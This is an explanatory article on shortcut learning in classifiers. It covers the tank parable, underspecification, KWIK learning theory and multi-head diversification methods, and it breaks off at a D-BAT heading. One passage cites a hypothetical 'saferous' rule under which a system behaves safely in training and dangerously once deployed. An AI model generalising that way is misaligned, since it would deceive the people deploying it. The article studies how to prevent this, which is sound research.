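# Asking programmers which feature a classifier should use: a remedy for shortcut learning

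## Why do classifiers learn the wrong feature, and what is the proposed remedy?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs with a tank and photographs without one. Instead of writing the sorting rule by hand, programmers now usually collect examples, which people label, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. The labels show which examples belong together, but not why. If the examples in one category share two properties, a program can match the labels by relying on either, so it may rely on one the programmers didn't intend. Researchers call an unintended property a shortcut when it predicts the labels in the training data but fails elsewhere.

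One proposed remedy is for the system to look for several features that explain the labels equally well, represent each of them separately, and ask its programmers which one to use. Writers on AI safety described this idea in the mid-2010s, and since about 2022 machine-learning researchers have built methods that carry out parts of it.

### The tank parable

The usual example is a story about the US army. *Detecting Tanks* (Kaufman, 2015) quotes the version that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published in 1992. The army trains an early neural network (a program with many numbers that training adjusts) to recognise tanks partly hidden behind trees. The network does well, even on photographs held back from training. To make sure, the researchers take more pictures in the same woods, and the network fails on them completely. Someone then notices that all the original pictures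 with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to distinguish woods with shadows from woods without them.

The tank story is probably untrue. The Dreyfus brothers called it a "legend" in 1992 and cited no source, and Kaufman points out that Hubert Dreyfus repeated the passage without that word in a book published the same year. Later versions changed the details. In Fraser (1998), the tanks were photographed under cloud and the empty forest in sunshine. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) attributes to the Dreyfuses a story about a network that distinguished Soviet from American tanks, but their passage describes only woods with and without tanks. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects more than twenty versions and finds no primary source for any. Its best guess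 is that the story began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles, probably in the early 1960s, about a network that could find tanks. He remembered suggesting that the network had only learned to separate bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not claim that anybody had checked.

Classifiers do make this mistake. The same essay quotes Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whose laboratory photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The bubbles that formed in the alcohol differed from day to day, and the classifier identified the classes by the bubbles and ignored the insects. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) cites a more serious case from medicine, an examination of a chest X-ray dataset in which many patients with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, already had a thin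 drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier trained on such images can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients, the ones it is meant to help.

### Four kinds of photograph

In a simplified version of the parable, photographs differ only in whether they show a tank and whether they are bright, which makes four kinds. The programmers want a tank detector, but their source data, the labelled examples they use to train the classifier, contain only two of the four kinds.

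| Photograph | In the source data? | Answer of the rule "tank" | Answer of the rule "bright" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, with tank | yes | yes | yes |
| Dim, without tank | yes | no | no |
| Dim, with tank | no | yes | no |
| Bright, without tank | no | no | yes |

On the source data the two rules give the same answer every time. A thousand more photographs from the same two days would change nothing. Neither would a test on held-back photographs, because those come from the same two days as well, and this is how the network in the parable passed its first test. Lee and colleagues state the point in general form. They consider all the functions f that a learner could choose, and collect those whose average loss L(f) on the source distribution is at most some small number ε:

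F(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ ε }

Any two members of this set make nearly identical predictions on source examples, so training or testing on source data gives programmers no reason to prefer one to the other. In this condition, called underspecification, several functions fit the training data equally well but disagree on new data.

In the photograph example, a rule assigns yes or no to each of four kinds of photograph, so there are sixteen possible rules. The source labels fix two of the answers, leaving four rules: "tank", "bright", "tank and bright", and "tank or bright". The compound rules are easy to overlook, but they affect how many questions a programmer has to answer. If only "tank" and "bright" are possible, one label for a dim photograph with a tank decides between them. If all four are possible, a "yes" label for that photograph still leaves "tank" and "tank or bright", so someone must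 also label a bright photograph without a tank.

In the example, the correlation is complete, meaning that the intended feature and the shortcut agree on every source example. When the correlation is incomplete, they disagree on a few source examples, say five tanks photographed at dusk. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023; OOD stands for "out of distribution") measures the correlation with a "spurious ratio", the proportion of examples on which the shortcut rule and the true labels agree. In that paper, a ratio of 1 means complete correlation, 0.5 means that the shortcut carries no information, and 0 means that it is always wrong.

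When the correlation is 0.99, the training procedure can give extra weight to the few exceptions. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) observe in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* that most existing work on shortcuts does something like this. This is impossible when the correlation is 1, because there are no exceptions.

A shortcut causes errors on the target data, the usually unlabeled examples from the setting where people will use the classifier. Daniels and colleagues define the mix rate as the share of target examples on which the candidate features disagree. If the mix rate is 10%, one photograph in ten from the field is either dim with a tank or bright without one. A brightness detector then scores 90% on average but gets every one of those photographs wrong. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of true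 class and shortcut value where the classifier does worst, which is zero in this example.

### Simplicity bias

Underspecification explains how a classifier can learn brightness, but not why it would learn brightness rather than tanks. Part of the reason is that ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), fits one classifier to minimise average error on the source data. This objective does not favour the intended feature over an equally accurate shortcut, and the classifier tends to learn whichever is easier, a tendency called simplicity bias.

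Brightness is very easy to learn because it is just a sum over all the pixels. Identifying a half-hidden tank requires detectors for edges, then for shapes, then for parts of a vehicle at any position in the frame. Training also changes the network only in response to errors, so once brightness accounts for the labels, little error remains to make the network learn to detect tanks. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) give a similar example in *Concept Extrapolation*, with wolves on snow and foxes on grass, where a classifier may learn to distinguish white from green instead of wolves from foxes.

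Lee and colleagues cite earlier experiments to argue that this bias makes ordinary training perform poorly on underspecified data. They add that training several networks separately and seeing where they differ also fails, because each network is biased towards the same simple function and so they mostly make the same mistake.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that a modern network is unlikely to learn brightness instead of tanks. Programmers now routinely brighten, darken and crop training images at random, they usually start from a network that has already learned edges and shapes from a large collection of photographs, and standard diagnostics would probably expose a brightness detector before anyone deployed it. But in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman fine-tuned CLIP, a large pretrained image model, to separate images of tanks on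 bright days from images of forests on dark days. It separated the training images perfectly. They then ran it on unlabelled images in which tanks and brightness were less closely linked, and ranked a random 30 by the classifier's confidence that each showed a tank. The top half of the ranking, which should have held the tanks, had more images without a tank than with one.

So prior training on other photographs does not guarantee that a classifier will learn the right feature. The demonstration is small, however, and it comes from Aligned AI, a company that was recruiting testers for its own remedy. The post does not mention random changes of brightness during training, one of the safeguards the essay relies on. But that kind of safeguard works only against features somebody has thought of, and nobody in Dietterich's laboratory had thought of bubbles.

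### The remedy in four steps

Programmers can say which feature they meant even if the labels don't determine it. The proposal has four steps, each with its own requirements.

1. Find the candidate features. A candidate feature is any property of the input that explains the training labels well enough to be what the programmers meant. The system needs some way around simplicity bias, so that it does not stop at the first feature that fits. In most current methods it also needs unlabelled target data on which the candidates come apart. If the intended feature is not among the candidates, no answer from the programmers can rescue the result.
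2. Represent the candidates separately. The usual device is one shared network with several heads, which are output layers that each learn to represent one candidate. Each head has to follow a single feature that a person would recognise, and a blend of tanks and brightness is of little use.
3. Show the programmers how the candidates differ. The system can present a disagreement example, an input to which two candidates give different labels, such as a dim photograph with a tank. It might instead describe the candidates in words. Either way, the difference has to be one that a person can see.
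4. Act on the programmers' choice. Somebody must be available who knows the right answer, and the system must then use the chosen feature and stop using the others.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the method with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. One head learns the animal and another the background, and the label of a single cow in a desert shows which head to keep. Leask and colleagues report the same outcome for their tanks. Their algorithm flagged a second feature besides brightness, and a person could tell which of the resulting classifiers detected tanks from the two images on which they disagreed most. The post did not describe the method, which the company left to a later paper.

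Besides asking programmers about the candidates, one can keep them all to gauge uncertainty, as Daniels and colleagues suggest. If the heads disagree on an input, nobody should trust the classifier on it.

### Where the proposal came from

The idea came from concern about AI systems far more capable than tank detectors. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) asked how a machine could learn what people value from labelled examples of good and bad outcomes. He wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the safety of advanced AI. His example was a training set that rates happy people high and suffering people low. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and a powerful system could satisfy that rule by building animatronic dolls. The programmers would never have thought to include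 such dolls with a low rating.

Soares concluded that a safe learner must identify plausibly relevant dimensions that its training data leave unresolved, and ask its operators about them. He warned that a system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and ask whether the happy people need brains only long after the programmers had lost interest. The system therefore also has to judge which ambiguities a person would care about.

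Yudkowsky (2015), in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, stated the proposal most plainly. A person looking at the tank photographs might notice several concepts that somebody could be trying to convey, and ask: "Which of these possible categories did you mean?" His main addition was to distinguish this question from the kind computer scientists had long studied, in which a learner asks for labels on borderline cases to locate the boundary of a concept. Suppose such a learner has settled on brightness. It might show the user random pixel fields of medium brightness. The user, unaware of what the learner is testing, answers "not tanks", and the learner concludes that only very sunny pictures count. The learner still has the wrong concept, even though every answer is correct, because its questions refine the brightness concept without identifying the other concept that fits the photographs.

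Yudkowsky also listed possible approaches, such as blanking out the concept the system has already learned and training again to see whether it can learn something substantially different. Later training methods have much the same aim, and reward classifier heads for making different predictions.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Identifying ambiguous inductions* objected that a moderately sophisticated system could predict what a person would say when shown the two classifications, so the difficulty is getting the system to care about the answer, not to infer it. Soares similarly suggests that a system with a good enough model of people may already have the data to infer that they care more about brains than about breezes. A reply in the comments was that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what a "user" "wants", cannot rely on that knowledge in every basic inference. Easier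 inferences can support harder ones, but somebody has to work out how far to trust the lowest level. The objection is stronger for a system that already models people well than for an image classifier, which has no model of its programmers.

Taylor and colleagues, also at MIRI, made this a research problem under the name inductive ambiguity identification, which they took from a 2014 research agenda by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. The goal was to find robust techniques that detect such ambiguities automatically and query the user only when necessary. They then considered existing machine learning methods. A Bayesian classifier, which keeps a probability for each possible setting of its parameters, would become unsure about the photographs it should be unsure about if one of its variables tracked how much light levels matter, but the hard part is getting such a variable into the model. Ordinary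 neural networks are notoriously overconfident. Active learning, in which a learner requests the labels that would rule out some of its remaining hypotheses, comes closest, but it usually assumes either that the possible rules are very simple or that the test examples come from a distribution the learner could already sample during training. Taylor and colleagues judged these assumptions far too strong, and neither holds for a tank detector in the field.

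Concept extrapolation is a separate line of work associated with Stuart Armstrong. A primer by Franklin and colleagues, including Armstrong, introduces it with the definition of death. People once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it, and a police robot using the old definition would arrest them. Franklin and colleagues call this separation of features "model splintering" and argue that it can happen to every concept outside mathematics. The problem therefore extends beyond accidents of data collection, such as the brightness of the tank photographs, to definitions that were sound until the world changed. A programmer's answer can become outdated in the same way, so Franklin and colleagues consider continued retraining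 during use essential.

Daniels and colleagues later defined concept extrapolation mathematically as reproducing the intended concept on the target data, given only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. This is impossible without further information when the concepts are completely correlated, so they set an intermediate goal called diverse generalisation. The system must learn one classifier for each of the correlated concepts, without knowing which concept the programmers want. A few labelled target examples are then used to pick out the right classifier. They measure success by adding up the classifiers' error rates on the target data, each for its matching concept, so a system that captures brightness perfectly but misses tanks still scores badly.

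## What does learning theory promise a system that asks when it is unsure?

In learning theory, computer scientists prove how many examples, mistakes or questions a learning program needs. The strongest result for a program that asks questions is that, under certain conditions, it never gives a wrong answer and asks only a limited number of times. An image classifier rarely meets those conditions, the most demanding of which is that the correct rule must be among the rules the program considers.

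### Active learning

An active learner keeps a set of hypotheses, which are possible rules for labelling inputs, and requests labels that eliminate some of them. Well-chosen questions greatly reduce the number of labels it needs. Suppose the programmers really do want to separate bright photographs from dim ones, and the learner must find the cut-off on a brightness scale of 1,000 steps. It can ask about a photograph in the middle of the scale, discard half the possible cut-offs, and repeat with the rest. Ten questions are enough, because ten halvings reduce 1,000 possibilities to one. Labels for randomly chosen photographs would narrow the range much more slowly.

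### The KWIK game

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, proposed a framework that, unlike much of active learning, makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. They designed it for programs whose own behaviour affects what they see next. The framework, KWIK for short, is a game between a learner and its environment:

1. Both sides know a class H of hypotheses, a tolerance ε and an acceptable probability of failure δ. The environment picks the true rule h* from H and keeps it secret.
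2. In each round the environment picks an input x, which may be the most awkward one it can find.
3. The learner either gives an answer within ε of the true value h*(x) or outputs ⊥, which means "I don't know".
4. One answer outside the tolerance loses the game. After ⊥, the learner sees the label and the game continues.

The learner must win with probability at least 1 − δ, and it may output ⊥ only a limited number of times. This is stricter than the older guarantees. In the "probably approximately correct" model, the learner receives a batch of labelled examples and must then do well on further inputs from the same distribution. In the mistake-bound model, it answers every time, and the guarantee limits how often it is wrong.

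Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program looking for the lowest-cost path through a network. Three numbers describe each step of a path, and the cost of the step is a weighted sum of them, with weights the program has to learn. It has observed that a step described by [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one described by [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Both the weights [1, 1, 1] and the true weights, [1, 2, 0], fit these observations. A program that settles on the wrong weights overestimates the cost of the best path and never tries it.

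A KWIK learner works out which costs the observations determine. A step described by [0, 1, 1] must cost 2 whatever the weights are, because it is the difference between the two steps already observed. The cost of [0, 0, 1] could be anything, so the learner outputs ⊥. If there are d unknown weights and no noise, it needs at most d such questions, because each answer adds information that could not be worked out from the earlier ones. The program that guessed had a small version of the tank problem, because two rules fitted its data and it used one without checking the other.

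### Eliminating hypotheses

For a finite class and noise-free labels, Li and colleagues give a simple algorithm. The learner keeps a list of every hypothesis that fits the labels so far. When an input arrives, it computes each remaining hypothesis's answer. If the answers all agree, it gives that answer, which must be correct because the true rule is on the list. Otherwise, it outputs ⊥, sees the label, and deletes every hypothesis whose answer differs from the label.

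Each question therefore deletes at least one hypothesis. The list starts with |H| hypotheses and the true one always stays, so the system asks at most |H| − 1 questions.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them, so a fight breaks out whenever the first is present without the second. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that memorised outcomes might have to see them all. But there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the elimination algorithm asks at most 89 times.

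In the tank example, the photographs of bright tanks and dim empty woods leave four hypotheses. The bound is therefore three questions. The hypotheses disagree on both of the other kinds of photograph:

| Photograph | "tank" | "bright" | "tank and bright" | "tank or bright" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim, with tank | yes | no | no | yes |
| Bright, without tank | no | yes | no | yes |

One label for each kind of photograph is enough, which is one question fewer than the bound. Whichever label a dim tank gets, it rules out two of the four hypotheses, and the label for a bright empty field then decides between the remaining two. The order of the photographs doesn't matter.

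Taylor and colleagues used only two hypotheses when they applied KWIK to the tank story, one for the type of tank and one for brightness. With only two, a single label can rule out one and leave the other as the learner's answer, even if both are wrong. Suppose the programmers wanted only clearly visible tanks, so that the right rule was "tank and bright". They would label the dim tank "no", and the learner would delete "tank", leaving only "bright". It would then report a tank in every sunny empty field and never ask another question.

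The algorithm includes a check for this kind of failure. If no hypothesis remains, the true rule was not in H. But with yes-or-no labels, the learner's questions can never trigger this check. The learner asks only when some of the remaining hypotheses predict "yes" and others predict "no", so either label leaves at least one hypothesis. Once the remaining hypotheses all agree, the learner stops asking and receives no more labels that could reveal its mistake.

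### Why not list every rule?

The assumption that H contains the true rule is called realizability. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk by Jessica Taylor, names it as one of the main problems with KWIK. The real world is too large to represent inside a learner, so none of the learner's hypotheses can describe it completely.

A longer list is more likely to include the true rule, but it also requires the learner to ask more questions. The four hypotheses in the table are all the rules that fit the source data, so the learner had to ask about both kinds of photograph it had not seen. At any scale, if H contains every possible rule, then for each new input exactly half of the rules that fit so far output "yes" and half output "no". The learner must ask about every new input, and no answer helps it predict the next one.

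In an example from AI safety, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defines "saferous" to mean safe while a condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. E can be any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding when people use the system. Training examples of safe behaviour are therefore equally good examples of saferous behaviour. There are endless such conditions, and each gives another rule that fits the examples. A learner has to exclude or discount most of the rules that fit before it can conclude anything, and it can't work out which ones from the labels.

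Even a restricted class of rules can require many examples or questions. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) considers rules that output "yes" for exactly one combination of n yes-or-no properties. In the worst case, a KWIK learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 examples to identify the rule with certainty, which is over a million when n is 20. A learner that is allowed one mistake can answer "no" until it meets the exception. Li and colleagues report a similar gap for conjunctions, which are rules of the form "A and B and C". With n properties, a learner that guesses makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. "Tank and bright" involves only two properties, so it requires few questions, but a useful classifier would have to consider many more properties.

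Noise increases the number of labels a learner needs, because one label can no longer eliminate a hypothesis. To estimate the probability that a biased coin lands heads, Li and colleagues' method needs about (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses, which is 185 for an error of at most 0.1 (ε) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). Similarly, if labellers disagree about a photograph, a KWIK learner that had to estimate how often they say "tank" would need many labels for it, whereas one is enough without noise. For linear rules with d weights, noise raises the bound from d questions to roughly d³/ε⁴. In 2016 Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few dimensions.

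### Weaker assumptions

Li and colleagues left open the problem of how KWIK could work when the true rule is outside H. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, allowed the best hypothesis to be only approximately right and found that learning can then be substantially slower, even for simple problems. Taylor and colleagues say that even for linear rules, the number of labels needed may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If it doubled with each added dimension, 30 dimensions would require about a billion labels.

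Another way to drop the assumption of realizability is to settle for a weaker guarantee. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) assigns a loss to each abstention and bounds the learner's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best rule in its class. The bound does not limit the errors that the best rule itself makes. If the best rule available is "bright", a learner with almost no regret can still make nearly as many errors as a brightness detector.

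In her talk, Taylor suggested a condition she called a grain of truth. The learner has a prior Q, which assigns a probability to each rule f before any labels arrive. This prior is wrong in some way, and there is an unknown correct prior P. The condition is that, for some number k,

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k for every f

So any rule that is likely under P has at least one kth of that probability under Q. This limits how badly the learner can misjudge a risk. Multiplying both sides by the harm that would follow if f were true, then adding up over all the rules, shows that the expected harm under P is at most k times the expected harm under Q. If k is 100, and the learner answers only when its own estimate of the expected harm is below 1 in 100,000, the correct figure is below 1 in 1,000. The learner can be this careful without knowing which part of its prior is right.

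The condition is weaker than requiring a correct prior, but a learner that has left out the intended rule still fails it. If the true rule is certainly "tank", P assigns it probability 1, so Q must assign it at least 1/k. If Q assigns it zero, no value of k satisfies the condition. If Q assigns it a small positive probability, a large enough k works, but the learner then has to abstain more often to get the same protection. MIRI describes the early results as promising for some tasks, including supervised learning with one example at a time, but the work was unfinished.

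### Later work on learners that abstain or ask

More recent theory mostly keeps realizability and relaxes other parts of KWIK. One group of papers uses a model by Goel and colleagues in which an adversary can add any number of inputs to "clean" ones drawn independently from a single distribution. All labels are correct. A wrong answer counts against the learner on any input, but an abstention counts against it only on a clean one.

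*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) asks whether such a learner has to know the clean distribution in advance. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, proved that it doesn't, as long as the adversary fixes its inputs beforehand and the class has finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. The class of brightness cut-offs is infinite but has VC dimension 1, so these results cover classes far too large for the elimination algorithm.

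A learner does worse when it doesn't know the distribution of clean inputs. Yu and Blanchard showed that over T rounds, for any α between 0 and 1, an adversary can force such a learner into at least T^α/32 expected mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 expected needless abstentions, meaning abstentions on clean inputs. With a million rounds and α = 1/2, that is about 31 mistakes or 500 needless abstentions. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, then found algorithms that match the best possible trade-off up to a constant factor. For a class of VC dimension d, these make about T^α mistakes and d·T^(1−α) needless abstentions. A learner that knows the clean distribution can keep its mistakes proportional to d log T, with at most two expected needless abstentions.

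This scoring suits a program under attack better than it suits a tank detector. If the source photographs are the clean inputs, the rules "tank" and "bright" agree on all of them. Any photograph on which the rules disagree counts as injected, so the learner can abstain on it without penalty. A detector could therefore abstain on every dim photograph of a tank without being penalized, but it would be useless on a cloudy day unless somebody supplied the answers.

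Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can ask a mentor for help and whose mistakes may be irreparable. They show that, in general, the learner must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor shrink to zero over time.

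Their learner decides when to ask by relying on an assumption called local generalization. If it uses the mentor's action for a past input x′ on a new input x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is assumed to change by at most L‖x − x′‖, where L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. How useful this is depends on how the system measures distance. A half-hidden tank changes few pixels, so if distance means difference in pixels, an image of a dim wood with a tank is very close to an image of the same wood without one. The assumption would then hold only with a very large L, which rules out almost nothing. A representation that places tanks far from trees would help, but finding one is much of the original problem.

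*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor and has the learner refrain from acting on inputs far from the familiar ones. This approach may also miss shortcuts. A photograph of a tank in dim light need not look strange to the learner, because the training set contained both tanks and dim woods, though never together.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) addresses realizability with a universal Bayesian prior, which gives some probability to every computable hypothesis and so includes the intended rule if any computer could follow it. When uncertainty makes acting risky, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor, and the paper proves that the agent's own policy won't trigger any given simple event before a mentor has done so. But nobody can compute this prior exactly, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

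### A boundary or a different concept

None of these guarantees involves concepts. A KWIK learner treats two brightness rules with slightly different cut-offs as two hypotheses, and "tank" as a third. A person would see two ideas, brightness and tanks, and a vague boundary for brightness. Yudkowsky used his grey pixel fields to draw this distinction between two different ideas and one idea with a vague boundary.

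A numerical example shows how the two differ. Suppose a learner has 1,000 rules of the form "bright enough to pass cut-off t", where each t falls between the brightness of the dim training photographs and that of the bright ones, plus the rule "tank". All 1,001 rules fit the source data. For an image of grey pixels halfway along the range, 500 rules answer "yes" and 501 answer "no". For a bright photograph of an empty field, all the brightness rules answer "yes" and only the tank rule answers "no".

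A learner that tries to halve its list will therefore choose the grey field. The person answers "no", since there is no tank in it, and the learner asks about a slightly brighter field. After about ten such questions, one brightness rule and "tank" remain. The learner will eventually ask about a photograph that separates these two if it continues until only one rule is left, but it may never do so if it stops once the remaining rules agree on nearly all its photographs, or if the person loses patience. Labelling a bright empty field "no" at the start would have eliminated all 1,000 brightness rules. In Yudkowsky's version, "tank" isn't on the list, and asking more questions about brightness won't add it.

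Li and colleagues' "union algorithm" comes close to making the distinction. It runs a separate learner for each of k classes of rule, such as one for brightness and one for tanks. It outputs ⊥ when any learner is unsure, which is a question about a boundary, or when two learners give different answers, which is a question about which concept is right. Each disagreement eliminates at least one learner, so there can be at most k − 1 questions about which concept is right, however many cut-offs the brightness learner has to consider. (The paper's formula for the total has 1 − k where its proof gives k − 1. For two classes of one rule each, the formula gives a limit of −1 questions.) But the programmers must divide the rules into classes beforehand, so they must already have thought of brightness.

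So labels can separate two concepts if the learner represents both and a person sees an input on which they differ. The person must also recognise what the input shows. A dim photograph with a plainly visible tank meets these requirements. A random pixel field meets them only if it is bright enough for the brightness rules to classify it as a tank. It also helps if somebody already suspects the shortcut. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) reports experiments in which targeted evidence corrected or reduced errors that had become stable, including a classifier's reliance on a shortcut, but the experimenters knew the truth and which error to test for.

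The learner can also request something other than a label, such as a counterexample to its current rule. Taylor and colleagues mention work by Beygelzimer and colleagues in which such requests sometimes speed up learning exponentially. A person who knows that the learner's rule is "bright photographs contain tanks" can reply with a dim photograph of a tank, even if the learner would never have chosen that photograph. The learner still needs some way to represent tanks before it can use the reply.

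If two concepts agree on every input the learner meets, labels can't show which is right. This does no immediate harm, since both give the right answer. A KWIK learner doesn't have to choose between them. It can keep both and ask for a label when they first disagree, whereas ordinary training keeps only one. A neural network has too many possible settings to list all the alternatives, so neural methods train a few heads to stand in for the list.

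## How can one network be trained to hold several candidate features?

Training several networks on the same labels, each from different random starting weights, produces several classifiers, but it doesn't help with shortcuts because of simplicity bias. Engineers call such a group of networks an ensemble and usually use it to average out errors.

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) showed this with collages. Each collage had four blocks, one from each of four standard image collections: handwritten digits, house numbers, clothing, and photographs of objects such as cars. In the training images, any one block was enough to predict the label, so there were four candidate features of different difficulty. They trained 32 networks at a time and repeated the experiment five times. Every network relied on the handwritten digit alone. On test images where only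 one of the other blocks still matched the label, none did better than a coin toss.

Ensembles fail in a different way when the features are equally easy to learn. Lee and colleagues trained independent networks on points with three coordinates, using labels that did not determine which coordinate mattered. Each network used a roughly equal mix of all three. So a programmer who trains a hundred ordinary networks might get a hundred that detect brightness, or a hundred that use similar mixes of brightness and tanks, but probably not one that detects brightness and another that detects tanks.

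### The shared recipe

Four methods deal with this by changing what training minimises. They all fit the source labels with every head, and add a penalty when two heads are too similar. For heads f₁, f₂ and so on, the general form is

total loss = Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ A(fᵢ, fⱼ)

L(fᵢ) is the ordinary loss of head i on the source data. For each example it equals −ln p, where p is the probability the head gives to the correct label. This is 0.01 when p is 99%, 0.69 when p is 50%, and 4.6 when p is 1%. A(fᵢ, fⱼ) measures how similar two heads are, and the number λ sets how strongly training penalizes that similarity.

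The first term makes all the heads give the same answers on source examples, so any difference between them must appear elsewhere. The methods differ in how they measure similarity and which data they measure it on.

Heads that share the rest of the network each add few adjustable numbers. In a small network that Lee and colleagues trained on the collages, each additional head added 34, while each separate network of the same design needed 3,394. But if the shared part has discarded the information that distinguishes a tank from a bush, no head can recover it.

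### Penalising aligned gradients

Teney and colleagues compare heads by their gradients. The gradient of a head is a list that records, for each number in its input, how much the head's output would change if that number rose slightly. Suppose the shared network sums up each photograph in two numbers, one for brightness and one for tank shapes. A head that relies only on brightness might have the gradient (1, 0), and a head that relies only on tank shapes might have (0, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 0 for this pair, but 1 for two brightness heads. The penalty is this product:

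δᵢⱼ(h) = ∇gᵢ*(h) · ∇gⱼ*(h)

Here h is the shared network's summary of a photograph, gᵢ is head i, and ∇ stands for the gradient. The star means that only the output for the head's top-scoring class counts. The complete objective adds the penalty over all pairs of heads and all source examples hₖ:

Σᵢ L(gᵢ) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ δᵢⱼ(hₖ)

Training goes as follows:

1. Start the heads from different random weights. Identical heads would receive identical adjustments and never separate.
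2. Pass a batch of labelled source images through the shared network and every head, and compute each head's ordinary loss.
3. Compute every head's gradient at those images, and add up the products for all pairs.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the total, and repeat with the next batch.

A standard approximation explains why this should make the heads differ on new photographs. Near a training example hₖ, the output of head i is roughly

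gᵢ(h) ≈ gᵢ(hₖ) + (h − hₖ) · ∇gᵢ(hₖ)

The labels fix the first part, so it is the same for every head. The penalty makes the second part differ between heads, and that part grows with distance from the training example. Pushing the heads' weights apart would not have this effect, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function. For instance, swapping two internal units along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs.

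This method needs no target data, which is its main practical advantage over the next three. But without target data, it has no way to determine which differences matter. A photograph has thousands of pixels, and two gradients can point in different directions without corresponding to two ideas a person would recognise. Lee and colleagues suspected a problem of this kind when their version of the method found only the digit after they doubled the height and width of the collages.

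### DivDis: independent answers

The other three methods compare what the heads answer on unlabelled images. Lee and colleagues call theirs DivDis, after "diversify and disambiguate".

The simplest approach would be to reward heads for giving opposite answers, but Lee and colleagues point out that opposite answers can come from the same feature. A head that calls every dim photograph a tank disagrees with a brightness detector every time, and both depend only on brightness. DivDis therefore trains heads to be statistically independent, meaning that one head's answer is no help in predicting the other's. It measures the dependence between two heads by their mutual information:

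MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Σₐ,ᵦ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over the possible pairs of answers, a from the first head and b from the second. Here p(a, b) is the share of target photographs that receive that pair of answers, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head alone. If the heads are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b), so every logarithm is zero. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. Two heads that each answer "tank" half the time share 1 bit whether they always agree or always disagree.

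There is a loophole. A head that answers "tank" for every target photograph shares no information with any other head, because its answer never varies. DivDis closes it with a second penalty on each head:

R(fᵢ) = Σₐ pᵢ(a) log [ pᵢ(a) / p(a) ]

Here pᵢ(a) is the share of target photographs to which head i gives answer a, and p(a) is a share that the programmers consider plausible, such as the share in the source labels. R is zero when the two match. If half the photographs should show tanks, a head that always answers "tank" incurs a penalty of 1 bit. The complete objective is

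Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ)

Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images.
2. Pass both batches through the shared network and all the heads.
3. Compute the ordinary loss on the source batch, and the two penalties on the target batch. Since heads output probabilities instead of plain answers, the program estimates p(a, b) by multiplying the two heads' probabilities for each image and averaging over the batch.
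4. Adjust the shared network and all the heads together.

Each step takes about twice as much computation as in ordinary training, because there are two batches to process. In Lee and colleagues' toy problem with points in a plane, both heads first learned much the same function as ordinary training produces, then split, one using the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one. With 20 heads, they spread out over the whole range of straight boundaries that fitted the labels. Some of these boundaries are diagonal and combine the two coordinates, so adding heads also adds candidates that a person would have trouble naming.

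### D-BAT: disagreement with an earlier network

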